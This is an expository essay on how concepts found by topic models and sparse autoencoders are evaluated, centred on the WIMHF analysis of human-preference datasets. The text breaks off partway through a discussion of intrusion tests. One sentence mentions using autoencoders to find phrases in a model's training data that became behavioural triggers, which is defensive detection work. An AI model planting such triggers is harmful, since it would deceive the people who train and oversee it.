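# What the history of topic-model evaluation teaches about concepts discovered automatically in text datasets

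## Topic models, text embeddings and sparse autoencoders

A topic model is a statistical model that summarises a collection of documents as a fixed number of recurring themes, inferred from the words alone. The standard one, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), dates from 2003, and researchers in sociology, medicine, political science and history use it to find out what is in collections too large to read. Researchers who study AI systems now use a newer tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), in much the same way. An SAE is a small neural network that breaks the numerical representation of a text into a few components, each of which ideally stands for something a person can name. Both tools produce categories that nobody specified beforehand, so someone has to decide which ones to trust.

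A researcher who wants to know what human raters reward in chatbot answers can study a preference dataset, which contains prompts, two or more candidate responses to each, and a record of which response a judge preferred. Its contents depend on who wrote the prompts, which models produced the responses and how, and who did the judging. Developers train language models on such data, so the models can learn the raters' habits, including ones the developers never noticed. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called WIMHF, which trains an SAE with 32 features on the differences between paired responses, has a language model describe each feature in a phrase, and drops the features whose descriptions fail a statistical check.

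On data from LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, 22 of the 32 features remained. Some are easy to accept. "Refuses user's request" applies to 16% of pairs and goes with a win rate 31 percentage points lower, while Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold type) applies to 45% and goes with a win rate 19 points higher. Others are harder to interpret. One, which applies to 1% of pairs, concerns responses that ignore an instruction to answer in a single word. Two more look like opposites, "answers immediately without asking clarifying questions" and "asks clarifying questions or gives context/caveats before answering", yet both have a slightly negative estimated effect on the win rate. Only 7 of the 22 are statistically significant predictors of the votes. Movva and colleagues call the descriptions "only a starting point" and recommend reading the underlying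 examples, which leaves open which features deserve that effort and what the reading should settle.

### Latent Dirichlet allocation

*Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003) starts from an imaginary procedure for generating documents. The procedure uses a fixed number of topics, each of which is a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary. A topic about football, for example, gives "goal" a high probability and "senate" a very low one. The procedure generates each document as follows.

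1. Choose a length, $N$ words.
2. Draw the document's topic shares, $\theta$, from a Dirichlet distribution. A draw from this distribution is a list of positive numbers that add up to one, so it can serve as the proportions of a mixture.
3. For each of the $N$ word positions, pick a topic $z_n$ at random according to the shares, then pick a word $w_n$ at random from that topic's word distribution.

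Nobody writes like this, of course. The use of the recipe is that a computer can run it in reverse, starting from the words and searching for the topics and shares that would have made those words likely. With $\alpha$ for the parameter of the Dirichlet distribution and $\beta$ for the table of word probabilities, the probability of one document $\mathbf{w}$ is

$$p(\mathbf{w}\mid\alpha,\beta)=\int p(\theta\mid\alpha)\prod_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{z_n}p(z_n\mid\theta)\,p(w_n\mid z_n,\beta)\;d\theta .$$

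The sum runs over the topics that could have produced each word, the product over the words, and the integral over all the topic shares the document might have had. Fitting the model means choosing $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to maximise the probability of the whole collection. No one can compute that probability exactly at realistic sizes, so Blei and colleagues maximised an approximation, step by step from a starting guess. The search can stall at a poor solution, so they built the starting guess by seeding each topic with five documents.

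A toy collection of four documents and six different words shows what comes out. Suppose the analyst asks for two topics. Setting aside the smoothing that the Dirichlet distribution adds, one tidy solution looks like this:

| Document | Words | Share of topic A | Share of topic B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | goal, goal, match, team | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | vote, vote, election, party | 0.00 | 1.00 |
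| 3 | team, vote, vote, election | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | goal, goal, match, party | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Topic A gives "goal" a probability of 0.5 and "match" and "team" 0.25 each. Topic B gives "vote" 0.5 and "election" and "party" 0.25 each. Under this solution, the chance that a given word of document 4 is "goal" is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, and the chance that it is "party" is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. An analyst would probably name the topics "sport" and "politics", but the model contains only the probabilities. In document 4, "party" may well mean a celebration after the match rather than a political party. LDA treats a document as a bag of words, ignoring their order, so only the other words in the document can help distinguish the two senses.

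The user of a real topic model sees the same two things on a larger scale: the most probable words for each topic and each document's topic shares. Blei and colleagues fitted 100 topics to 16,000 newswire articles and printed the top words of four, which they named "Arts", "Budgets", "Children" and "Education". The list for "Education" begins with school, students, schools, education and teachers, but Manigat, Namphy and Haiti appear further down. Manigat and Namphy were Haitian presidents. Their sample article, about a gift from the William Randolph Hearst Foundation to New York arts institutions, divides mainly among four topics, and the words of the foundation's name are assigned to different ones. They used "topic" as a convenient word for a mathematical object, and wrote in a footnote that "we make no epistemological claims regarding these latent variables" beyond their use in representing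 probability distributions.

Most later users have wanted more from it than that. *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2022) sampled 50 recent studies from outside computer science that cite the LDA paper and apply a topic model to language. In 94% of them, researchers used the model to discover categories for people to read, and in 64% they used the topic shares to classify individual texts. This is content analysis, which social scientists had long done by hand. Several people read a sample, propose a set of categories (a "codeset"), and then label every text with it. A topic model produces both the codeset and the labels in an afternoon, without the discussion among readers that used to inform them.

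### Text embeddings and the newer topic models

Word counts miss similarities in meaning between texts that use different words. "The film was superb" and "a wonderful movie" share no informative words, so in a bag-of-words model they are as far apart as any two texts. An embedding is meant to capture such similarities. It is a vector, a list of numbers, that a trained neural network assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The first widely used embeddings gave each word one vector. Later ones made a word's vector depend on the sentence around it, and current embedding models (embedders) produce a single vector for a whole sentence or document. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the embedder used in WIMHF, returns 1,536 numbers per text.

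The drawback of embeddings is that their individual coordinates, unlike word counts, generally mean nothing by themselves. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual explanation: an embedder has to represent far more properties of text than it has coordinates, so it spreads each property over many coordinates and uses each coordinate for many properties.

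Topic modelling took up neural networks in two ways. One is the neural topic model, which keeps LDA's picture of a document as a mixture of topics but changes how the model is fitted. The usual design, from Srivastava and Sutton (2017), joins LDA to a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data into a small random code and rebuild the data from it. It also replaces the Dirichlet distribution with one that is easier to train in such a network. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2025) lists the main weaknesses of neural topic models as an inflexible number of topics, a heavy bias toward text over other kinds of data, and posterior collapse, a training failure in which the code carries almost no information about the document.

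Embedding-clustering methods depart further from LDA. BERTopic, which Maarten Grootendorst published in 2022, embeds every document, groups nearby vectors into clusters, and then finds the words that distinguish each cluster from the rest. A topic here is a group of texts, and the words are its label. The method can use the information about synonyms and word order that the embeddings capture. In its basic form, though, it puts each document in a single cluster. Blei and colleagues designed LDA to avoid this restriction, since a document like their Hearst article belongs under both the arts and education.

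### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE also starts from embeddings, but it allows a text several components at once. The reasoning behind it is that a large dataset may touch on thousands of concepts while any one text involves only a few. So the network has many features available and may use only a handful of them on each text. It has two parts. The encoder turns an embedding $x$ into a list of feature activations $z$, and the decoder turns the activations back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the embedding. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, made standard:

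$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z+b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

$W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are tables of learned weights, and $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is a learned offset. The TopK rule keeps the $K$ largest activations and sets the others to zero. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one feature's direction in the embedding space. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) describes the network as selecting $K$ of these vectors and taking their weighted sum. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average squared error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$.

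A tiny case can be done by hand. Let the embedding have three coordinates and the SAE four features, with $K=2$ and the offset at zero. For simplicity the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, so each raw activation is just the inner product of the embedding with the feature's direction. (Some current SAEs do tie the two together in this way, as in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026); in others, such as those in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the two start out equal and then change separately.) Suppose a chatbot response has the embedding $x=(1.28,\ 1.54,\ 1.00)$, and suppose someone has already named the features:

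| Feature | Direction | Raw activation | After TopK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gives instructions | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| tells a joke | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.10 | 0 |
| uses a bulleted list | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| mentions cost | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.12 | 0 |

The first raw activation is 1.28 × 0.6 + 1.54 × 0.8 = 2.00, and the others are computed the same way. The decoder then computes 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.2, 1.6, 1.0). This differs from the original by (0.08, −0.06, 0), a squared error of 0.01, because TopK removed the weak joke feature. The three coordinates were hard to interpret, but the two remaining features show that the text strongly "gives instructions" and also "uses a bulleted list".

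Earlier SAEs added a second term, $\lambda\|z\|_1$, to the training loss instead of using TopK. This term penalised the sum of the activations and so pushed most of them to zero. Gao and colleagues preferred TopK because the penalty also shrinks activations that should stay large, and because TopK lets the researcher set the number of active features directly instead of searching for a value of $\lambda$ that produces it.

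The number of features in an SAE varies enormously. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on the internal activations of GPT-4. O'Neill and colleagues, who were among the first to apply SAEs to embeddings of whole texts, used between about 3,000 and 9,000 features for about 425,000 scientific abstracts. WIMHF has 32 features, which is closer to the number of topics in an ordinary LDA model, and about four are active on a given pair of responses. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to compare the responses of ten leading chatbots and found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities more often than the other nine. They also used SAEs to search the training data of an open model, Tulu-3, for phrases that had become triggers for particular behaviour.

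The training procedure doesn't refer to concepts. The loss rewards accurate rebuilding, and TopK limits how many features can be active for each text. The resulting directions often correspond to things people have words for, but this is an empirical finding and can fail. In an extreme case that Gao and colleagues point out, an SAE with unlimited features and $K=1$ could store a separate direction for every possible input and rebuild all of them perfectly, with no structure worth looking at. It therefore helps to distinguish features from concepts, as *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) does. A feature is a number that the network computes for each text, while a concept is a quality, put into words, that a text may or may not have. Labeling feature 17 "refuses user's request" means claiming that the feature tracks that concept.

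### Meaning, stability and truth

That claim can go wrong in three largely unrelated ways, since a feature may fail to be meaningful, stable or true of the data. A feature is meaningful if a person who looks at the texts or words it picks out can tell what they have in common. It is stable if it reappears when the method is rerun with a change that shouldn't matter, such as a new random starting point. It is true of the data if the texts really do differ in the way its description says, so that a count or correlation based on the feature measures the thing described.

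The first coordinate of an embedding is stable, since the same embedder returns the same number for the same text (give or take rounding), but it means nothing to a reader. Conversely, one run may yield a list on which every entry reads well, and the next run may yield a different list that is just as readable. The first few words of the "Education" topic make sense together, and the topic might come back run after run, but a historian who used its share of each article to measure how much the press wrote about schools would also be counting news from Haiti.

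Content analysts make similar distinctions when they evaluate human coders, and Hoyle and colleagues adopt three of their criteria. Stability means that the same coder would produce the same result again, reproducibility means that independent coders agree, and validity means that the categories correspond to what they are meant to measure. Hoyle and colleagues regard the first two as necessary but not sufficient, and they also require coherence, meaning how well a topic's words hang together for a reader. Because they consider validity hard to assess outside a specific research question, they check whether documents that share a topic also share a label assigned by people.

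A researcher using an SAE for discovery usually has no such labels. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are good for proposing concepts nobody thought to look for, but that simpler methods have tended to beat them when the concept is known in advance, as in detecting whether a text mentions a given subject. If that is right, the most valuable entries on the LMArena list are the ones the researcher did not expect, and those have no existing labels to check them against.

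## How concepts are extracted, and how the method resembles a topic model

Without human labels, a researcher has to judge an unexpected feature partly by the procedure that produced it. WIMHF learns features from pairs of responses, describes each feature in words, and estimates which features are associated with winning.

One pair of responses from Community Alignment shows how the steps work. In this dataset of conversations, annotators chose among four responses from one language model, which was prompted to give answers with "diverse values". One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event. One response recommended timeless pieces such as a black tuxedo. Another began by saying that sustainability should come first, even for formal events, and suggested renting or buying second-hand. The annotator preferred the response that recommended the tuxedo.

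### From two responses to 32 numbers

Call the sustainability response A and the tuxedo response B. (WIMHF assigns the letters at random, so that position carries no information.) The embedder turns each response into 1,536 numbers, and WIMHF subtracts one list from the other:

$$e_\Delta=e_A-e_B$$

Content that the two responses share, such as the subject of formal clothes, largely cancels out. The embedder receives only the responses, not the user's question.

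An SAE with 32 features then breaks $e_\Delta$ into components. Movva and colleagues train a new SAE for each dataset, and their design differs from the plain TopK version in three ways.

- **The limit on active features applies to a batch of pairs.** With $K=4$ and a batch of 100 pairs, the network keeps the 400 largest activations wherever they fall. One pair may keep seven and another only one. After training, a learned threshold replaces the batch rule and keeps the average at about four. This variant is known as BatchTopK.
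- **Activations can be negative.** A positive value means that response A shows more of the concept, and a negative value that B does. When Movva and colleagues allowed only positive values, the SAE learned redundant pairs of features, one for a concept's presence in A and another for the same concept's presence in B.
- **The loss has a nested, or "Matryoshka", form.** It adds the error of rebuilding $e_\Delta$ from the first eight features alone to the error of rebuilding it from all 32. This encourages a mixture of broad and detailed features.

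Suppose the SAE gives the clothing pair these activations, measured in standard deviations of each feature. The descriptions are real ones from Community Alignment, although at this point in the procedure the features are still only numbered:

| Feature | Activation |
| --- | --- |
| emphasizes sustainability & eco-friendly options | +2.0 |
| advocates minimalist, budget-friendly traditional choices | +0.7 |
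| focuses on luxury and exclusivity | −0.9 |
| centers on arts & creativity | −0.4 |
| the other 28 features | 0 |

The signs say that response A talks more about sustainability and thrift, while B has more luxury and more of a creative slant.

### From numbers to descriptions and effects

To describe a feature, WIMHF samples five pairs from the top 5% of its values and prompts GPT-5 to describe what most clearly distinguishes the two responses. It repeats this with different samples to get five candidate descriptions and keeps the one with the highest fidelity, which is the correlation between the feature's activations and the annotations a judge makes from the description alone. If even the best candidate has no statistically significant correlation, WIMHF drops the feature.

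The sustainability feature is easy to describe. In another pair where it is active, a beginner asks how to build a website, and one response opens with the environmental impact of web hosting. In a third, the user asks why remote work is growing, and one response discusses carbon emissions from commuting. Anyone shown five such pairs would probably describe the feature with much the same phrase. On Community Alignment, 31 of the 32 features passed the check, compared with only 16 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of comparisons about safety.

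The steps so far have not used the annotators' choices. Movva and colleagues call the features at this stage "measurable preferences" because they are the differences a vote could depend on. If both responses in every pair were equally secular, for example, no one could tell from the votes whether people prefer secular answers.

The votes enter in the last step, a logistic regression for each feature $j$:

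$$\Pr(A\text{ wins})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell_\Delta)$$

Here $z_j$ is the feature's activation, $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count between the responses, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The coefficient $\beta_j$ measures how the chance of winning changes with the feature when the length difference stays the same. The model controls for length because raters in many datasets favour longer answers. Without this control, features that mostly track length would look like separate preferences.

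When the regression lets effects differ between annotators, the sustainability feature has an average coefficient of −0.28. For the clothing pair, an activation of +2.0 multiplies the odds that A wins by $e^{-0.28\times 2.0}\approx 0.57$. If the responses were equally long and otherwise evenly matched, A's chance of winning would fall from 50% to about 36%. Movva and colleagues suggest that annotators disliked such responses because sustainability was irrelevant to their questions. They had to read the pairs to reach that explanation, because the SAE never received the questions.

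### What the prediction scores show

To check that the features capture something real about people's choices, Movva and colleagues predicted the votes from all of a pair's activations at once. They compared the result with a regression on the full embedding difference and with a reward model, a language model (here Llama-3.2-3B) that they fine-tuned to predict which response people prefer.

Their measure is the AUC, the probability that the predictor gives A a higher chance of winning in a random pair that A won than in a random pair that B won. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

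| Dataset | Reward model | Embedding difference | SAE features | SAE's share of the reward model's gain over chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| Mean | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 67% |

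HH-RLHF contains judgments of how helpful and harmless an assistant's answers are, PRISM contains conversations about values and contested subjects, and the Reddit data compares comments by their upvotes. Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets, but their reported averages, 0.672 for the SAE and 0.766 for the reward model, match the averages of the five datasets in the table. On average, the SAE retains 84% of the embedding difference's gain over chance.

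That is a good result for about four active features per pair. The SAE keeps most of the information about people's choices that a regression can find in the 1,536 numbers. Most of the shortfall against the reward model comes from the embedding step. The mean AUC drops by 0.063 from the reward model to the embedding difference, and by another 0.030 from the embedding difference to the SAE. Both drops are largest on HH-RLHF.

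Some of the missing information may be in the prompts. When Movva and colleagues added terms for how the prompt and response interact in a separate comparison, the AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674, though the average gain across datasets was under 0.01. They had also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness, so the scores apply to subjective conversations. If the embedder misses something that raters care about, no feature can represent it, and readers cannot tell from the finished list that it is missing.

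The AUC is also very weak evidence of whether the features are interpretable. The regression uses the features' activations, not their descriptions, so giving every feature the wrong name would not change the score. The score would also stay the same if someone replaced the sustainability and luxury features with their sum and difference. An ordinary logistic regression would adjust its coefficients and make the same predictions, but each new feature would combine both concepts.

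In *Beyond Top Words*, Joh and Yu (2026) provide direct evidence that features can carry useful information that a short phrase doesn't capture. They trained SAEs on document embeddings and fitted LDA to the resulting features instead of words. On 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of posts sorted by discussion group, they raised the number of active features per document from 8 to 32. The share of all features whose descriptions passed a strict check fell from 35.2% to 13.8%, but agreement between the topics and the real newsgroups rose from 0.56 to 0.66 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Removing the features with poor descriptions generally made the topics worse.

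### Two related methods

WIMHF adapts HypotheSAEs, a method for analyzing single texts that Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. HypotheSAEs looks for concepts that predict an outcome, such as the number of clicks on a headline or the party of a speaker in Congress. It trains an SAE on the embeddings of the texts and selects predictive features with Lasso, a regression that sets most coefficients to zero. A language model then describes only the selected features. Across three real datasets, 45 of its 60 hypotheses were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for each of three other methods. One hypothesis was that headlines mentioning surprise or shock attract more engagement.

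The researcher selects a numerical feature but ends up with a phrase, and the phrase may predict the outcome less well. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. Let $Z$ be 1 when the feature is active on a text, let $\hat Z$ be 1 when the described concept is present, and let $S$ be the difference in the average outcome between texts where each is 1 and texts where it is 0. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

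$$S(\hat Z)\;\ge\; S(Z)-\frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat Z=0],\,\Pr[Z=0])}$$

Precision is the share of texts containing the concept that also activate the feature. Recall is the share of texts activating the feature that also contain the concept. Suppose the feature is associated with a 0.30 difference in the outcome, the lower of precision and recall is 0.85, and both the feature and the concept are absent from 95% of texts. The difference associated with the concept is then at least $0.30-0.15/0.95\approx 0.14$. If the lower value is 0.6, the bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee a positive difference. The formula is most useful for very accurate descriptions or very large effects.

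Selecting features by how well they predict the outcome can mislead, even when every description is perfect. In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) give the example of speeches in Congress, where language about national parks predicts a speaker's party because public lands are unevenly spread across the states, although the parks are not inherently a partisan issue. A feature can also have opposite effects in two groups, which may cancel in the overall average. Xu, Liu and Ai extend HypotheSAEs so that researchers can compare texts within policy areas or time periods. WIMHF's standard regression controls only for length, so a feature it lists as having no significant effect might still have opposite effects for two kinds of question.

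Others have since put HypotheSAEs to new uses. For example, *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the approach to the stylistic habits that distinguish AI-written text.

Jiang and colleagues pass each text through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, instead of an embedder, and apply an existing SAE with 65,536 features to the model's internal activations at every token (a word or piece of a word). For each feature they keep the highest activation anywhere in the text, so a single strongly matching phrase is enough to mark a whole document. To compare two sets of documents, they count how often each feature occurs in each set and look at the largest differences. A language model condenses these differences into at most ten hypotheses, and a judge then checks every response against each hypothesis.

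The reader-model approach can miss different concepts than WIMHF does. It uses an SAE that the company Goodfire had already trained on a large collection of chatbot conversations, so the features don't depend on the dataset under study. This makes results easier to compare across datasets, but the features may not capture a distinction that matters only in a specialised dataset. Jiang and colleagues found descriptions for 61,521 of the features and suggest that the rest are missing because Goodfire removed many harmful ones. Someone studying how raters respond to harmful requests might need those features.

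### A derivation of the sparse autoencoder from a topic model

SAEs and topic models both describe a text as a mixture of a few recurring components. So far this likeness has been informal, but Girrbach and Akata argue that there is also a mathematical connection. They define the continuous topic model, an imaginary procedure like LDA's except that it generates embeddings instead of words. It generates an embedding $D$ as follows.

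1. Draw the document's topic shares, $\theta$, from a Dirichlet distribution, as in LDA.
2. Draw a number of contributions, $N$, from a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts.
3. For each contribution, pick a topic according to the shares. Draw a direction close to that topic's own direction, $\mu_k$, and draw a positive strength from a Gamma distribution, which covers the positive numbers.
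4. Multiply each direction by its strength, add up all the contributions, and add some random noise.

Each contribution is analogous to a word in LDA. In LDA, a document that is three-quarters sport and one-quarter politics is expected to have three-quarters of its words from the sport topic and the rest from the politics topic. In the continuous model, the document's expected embedding is similarly a weighted sum of a sport direction and a politics direction.

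Girrbach and Akata run the procedure in reverse using maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation, which chooses the hidden values that are most probable given the observed embedding. These values must reproduce the embedding well and also be plausible before one sees the embedding. Taking the negative logarithm of the probability turns these requirements into a sum of two terms, a reconstruction error and a penalty. The older kind of SAE, which penalises the sum of its activations, has a loss of the same form, though Girrbach and Akata need three assumptions to link the two.

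They let the number of contributions grow without limit while the typical strength shrinks, so the total stays finite. Many small contributions produce a smooth cloud of possible embeddings, which fits a squared-error loss better than the clumps that a few large ones would produce. In this limit a single number, $\kappa$, controls how closely the realised mixture follows the topic shares. When $\kappa$ is large, each topic's part of the total is almost exactly its share $\theta_k$. The document then reduces to a total strength $s$ and the shares, or equivalently to one activation per topic, $a_k=s\theta_k$.

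Every contribution from a topic points in the same direction. A sport topic therefore adds the same vector, apart from its strength, to a match report and to an article about transfer fees. If the topic directions are the columns of a matrix $W$, the embedding is $D=Wa$ plus noise, which is the form of the SAE's decoder.

**Independent topics.** Given the shares, knowing the strength of one topic doesn't help predict the strength of another. This is a strong assumption for chatbot responses, where refusals and apologies often occur together.

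With $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the noise, $b$ for the rate parameter of the Gamma distribution and $\alpha_k$ for the Dirichlet parameters, the quantity to minimise is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|D-Wa\|^2+b\,s+(1-\kappa)\log s+\sum_k(1-\alpha_k)\log\theta_k$$

If $\kappa$ and every $\alpha_k$ equal 1, the last two terms vanish. Since the activations are non-negative and add up to $s$, the remaining terms are the squared reconstruction error plus $b\|a\|_1$. Together, they are the loss of an SAE with a penalty on the sum of its activations.

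The derivation's weak point is that reducing the document to $s$ and $\theta$ requires a large $\kappa$, while the final formula requires $\kappa=1$. For a topic with a share of 0.5, the realised share has a standard deviation of about 0.05 when $\kappa$ is 100 and about 0.35 when $\kappa$ is 1. At $\kappa=1$, the realised mixture can therefore differ considerably from the shares that the derivation substitutes for it. It seems safer to treat the result as an explanation of why the two losses look alike than as a proof that an SAE is a topic model.

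For the TopK and BatchTopK versions, Girrbach and Akata still assume exact directions and independent topics but no longer take the limit of many contributions. Each activation then has some probability of being exactly zero. Finding the exact MAP solution would require comparing all possible sets of active topics, which usually takes too much computation. They interpret the TopK rule as a shortcut, in which the encoder picks a set of fixed size and the loss no longer penalises the activations. The researcher chooses the number of active topics instead of estimating it from the data.

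Neither derivation shows that real embeddings arise this way. If they did arise this way, training an SAE would be a reasonable way to recover the topics.

### Which lessons carry over

Girrbach and Akata's derivation does not cover WIMHF, for two reasons. It requires activations to be zero or positive, whereas WIMHF's can be negative, and it assumes independent topics, which they say Matryoshka SAEs like WIMHF's do not fit. The negative values are easier to accommodate. If each response has an embedding of the form $Wa$ plus noise, the difference between two embeddings is $W(a_A-a_B)$ plus noise, with positive and negative coefficients on the same topic directions. In the simplest version of the model, where each activation follows an exponential distribution and the two responses are independent, each difference in activation follows a Laplace distribution, and the penalty becomes $b\|a_A-a_B\|_1$,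 which again has the same form. However, two answers to one question are hardly independent, and this extension does not explain the nested loss.

Some lessons from topic modelling don't depend on how the method is derived. Topic models and SAEs both start from an arbitrary point and improve step by step, with no guarantee of reaching the best solution. In both, the researcher chooses the number of categories. Both also allow some changes that don't affect the fit, such as renumbering the topics in LDA or reversing the signs of both a feature's activations and its direction in WIMHF. Researchers therefore have good reason to rerun an SAE and compare the results, as topic modellers learned to do, as long as the comparison allows for a feature such as "uses lists" reappearing as "doesn't use lists".

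How closely a feature corresponds to a topic depends partly on the size of the SAE. WIMHF's SAE has as few features as many topic models have topics, but Girrbach and Akata's SAEs for individual datasets have 3,072 features, so they treat the features as "topic atoms" and merge them into 50 to 500 topics. Joh and Yu go further and use SAE features as the vocabulary from which a topic model builds its topics, as does *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025). The 65,536 features of the reader model are probably closer to words than to topics. Nobody will read all of a list that long, so the features people see depend on how it is ranked.

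Unlike a topic, a concept feature has no word list, so tests of whether a topic's top words belong together don't apply directly. Girrbach and Akata get around this by learning a word distribution for each feature after training the SAE. Their topics then do well on the usual scores, but those scores partly measure the added word distributions. Joh and Yu don't use word-based scores at all, because these would bring back the keywords that their method is meant to replace. It is hard to imagine characteristic words for a feature such as "answers immediately without asking clarifying questions".

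As with word lists, a few top items can still give a misleading picture of the whole. On LMArena the Markdown feature is active on 45% of pairs, but the describing model works from only five pairs in the top 5% of the feature's values. Those five may not show what the weaker activations have in common, just as someone reading the first few words of the "Education" topic could easily miss "Manigat" and "Namphy" further down.

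Because WIMHF works with differences between responses, a feature shows only how often two responses differ in some quality. An LDA topic's share, by contrast, gives a rough idea of how much of a collection concerns a subject. A WIMHF feature value of zero can mean that neither response has the quality or that both have it equally. If every response in a dataset mentioned sustainability to the same degree, the subtraction would remove it and no feature would reflect it.

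The features therefore depend heavily on how developers generate the responses. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models, and its features mostly concern style, tone and whether the model engages at all. Community Alignment's responses came from one model instructed to vary the values, and its features mostly concern content. Topic modellers already knew that the choice of documents shapes the topics, and with response pairs, the choice of which documents to compare also shapes the features.

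To trust a signed feature, one would also want to know that the responses at each end form a recognisable group. Topic models never needed this check, because a topic can be present or absent but has no opposite. A WIMHF feature has two ends, and the describing model names the concept from one side, using a negative phrase if necessary, so several descriptions on Community Alignment begin with "doesn't", as in "doesn't emphasize tech solutions".

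Embeddings also capture more than subject matter. Topic modellers often discard very common words before fitting a model, which removes much of a text's style. Girrbach and Akata note that embeddings retain sentiment, document length and style, and that an SAE may encode these alongside the themes. This is an advantage for WIMHF, since many of the features on the LMArena list concern formatting, tone or refusal. But the standard tests of topic models compare topics with subject labels such as newsgroups or academic fields, so a method could do very well on them and still be unreliable about tone.

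Joh and Yu found a hint that stylistic features are also harder to describe. They looked at features that were strongly tied to a topic but whose descriptions had failed the check. In a collection of Reuters news stories, 70.7% of these features appeared to concern format, register or numbers, compared with 5.4% in 20 Newsgroups, so the problem depends heavily on the kind of text. They sorted the features only roughly, using keywords in the descriptions.

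Finally, a language model names the concepts. With LDA, the analyst who names a topic has the word list at hand and can see what the name leaves out. Joh and Yu show how much the naming method matters by keeping the documents and their topic shares fixed and changing only how the topics are described. For one topic in 20 Newsgroups, methods based on words led to the name "Gun rights", while validated SAE features led to "American culture wars". For a topic about crude oil in the Reuters stories, a language model that read sample documents produced "Ecuador oil crisis", while the SAE features led to "OPEC oil market". An analyst who saw only the name would have had a different idea of what people were discussing, depending on the method.

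## Intrusion tests of whether people see a concept

Choosing between names like "Gun rights" and "American culture wars" only makes sense if readers see a common theme. In 2009 topic modellers rarely checked this. They printed a few good-looking word lists and measured how well their models predicted new documents. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) tested whether people saw a theme by giving them a task they could fail. They added an item from outside the group and asked people to find it.

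### Word intrusion and topic intrusion

In word intrusion, the researcher takes a topic's five most probable words, adds one intruder and shuffles the six. A judge tries to pick the word that doesn't belong. Most people readily find "apple" among dog, cat, horse, pig and cow. They can only guess when the six words are car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire, and a guess is right one time in six.

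The intruder needs a low probability in the topic being tested, because otherwise it might belong there. It also needs a high probability in some other topic, because judges might reject a rare word simply for being rare.

A topic's score is its model precision, the share of judges who find the intruder. For topic $k$ of model $m$, with $S$ judges,

$$\mathrm{MP}^m_k=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathbf{1}\big(i^m_{k,s}=\omega^m_k\big)$$

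Here $\omega^m_k$ is the intruder, $i^m_{k,s}$ is the word that judge $s$ chose, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't.

One LDA topic from New York Times articles had the top words committee, legislation, proposal, republican and taxis. Seven of the eight judges chose "taxis" as the intruder. At most one judge can have found the real intruder, so the precision was at most 0.125, below the 0.167 expected from guessing. But the judges were not guessing, since eight people choosing at random would give seven or more votes to a single word only about once in 7,000 topics. They evidently saw a political theme and agreed that one of the topic's words didn't fit it. A topic with no theme could get the same low score, but the wrong answers would be scattered over several words. The individual answers are therefore worth keeping along with the score.

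Topic intrusion tests the other half of a topic model's output, the topic shares of each document. The judge sees a document's title and first few sentences, and four topics, each represented by its eight most probable words. Three are the topics with the largest shares in the document. The researcher picks the fourth, the intruder, at random from the topics with low shares. The judge tries to identify the intruder, and a random guess is right one time in four.

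Chang and colleagues score this task with the topic log odds, which also depends on how wrong a wrong answer is:

$$\mathrm{TLO}^m_d=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\Big(\log\hat\theta^m_{d,j_*}-\log\hat\theta^m_{d,j_s}\Big)$$

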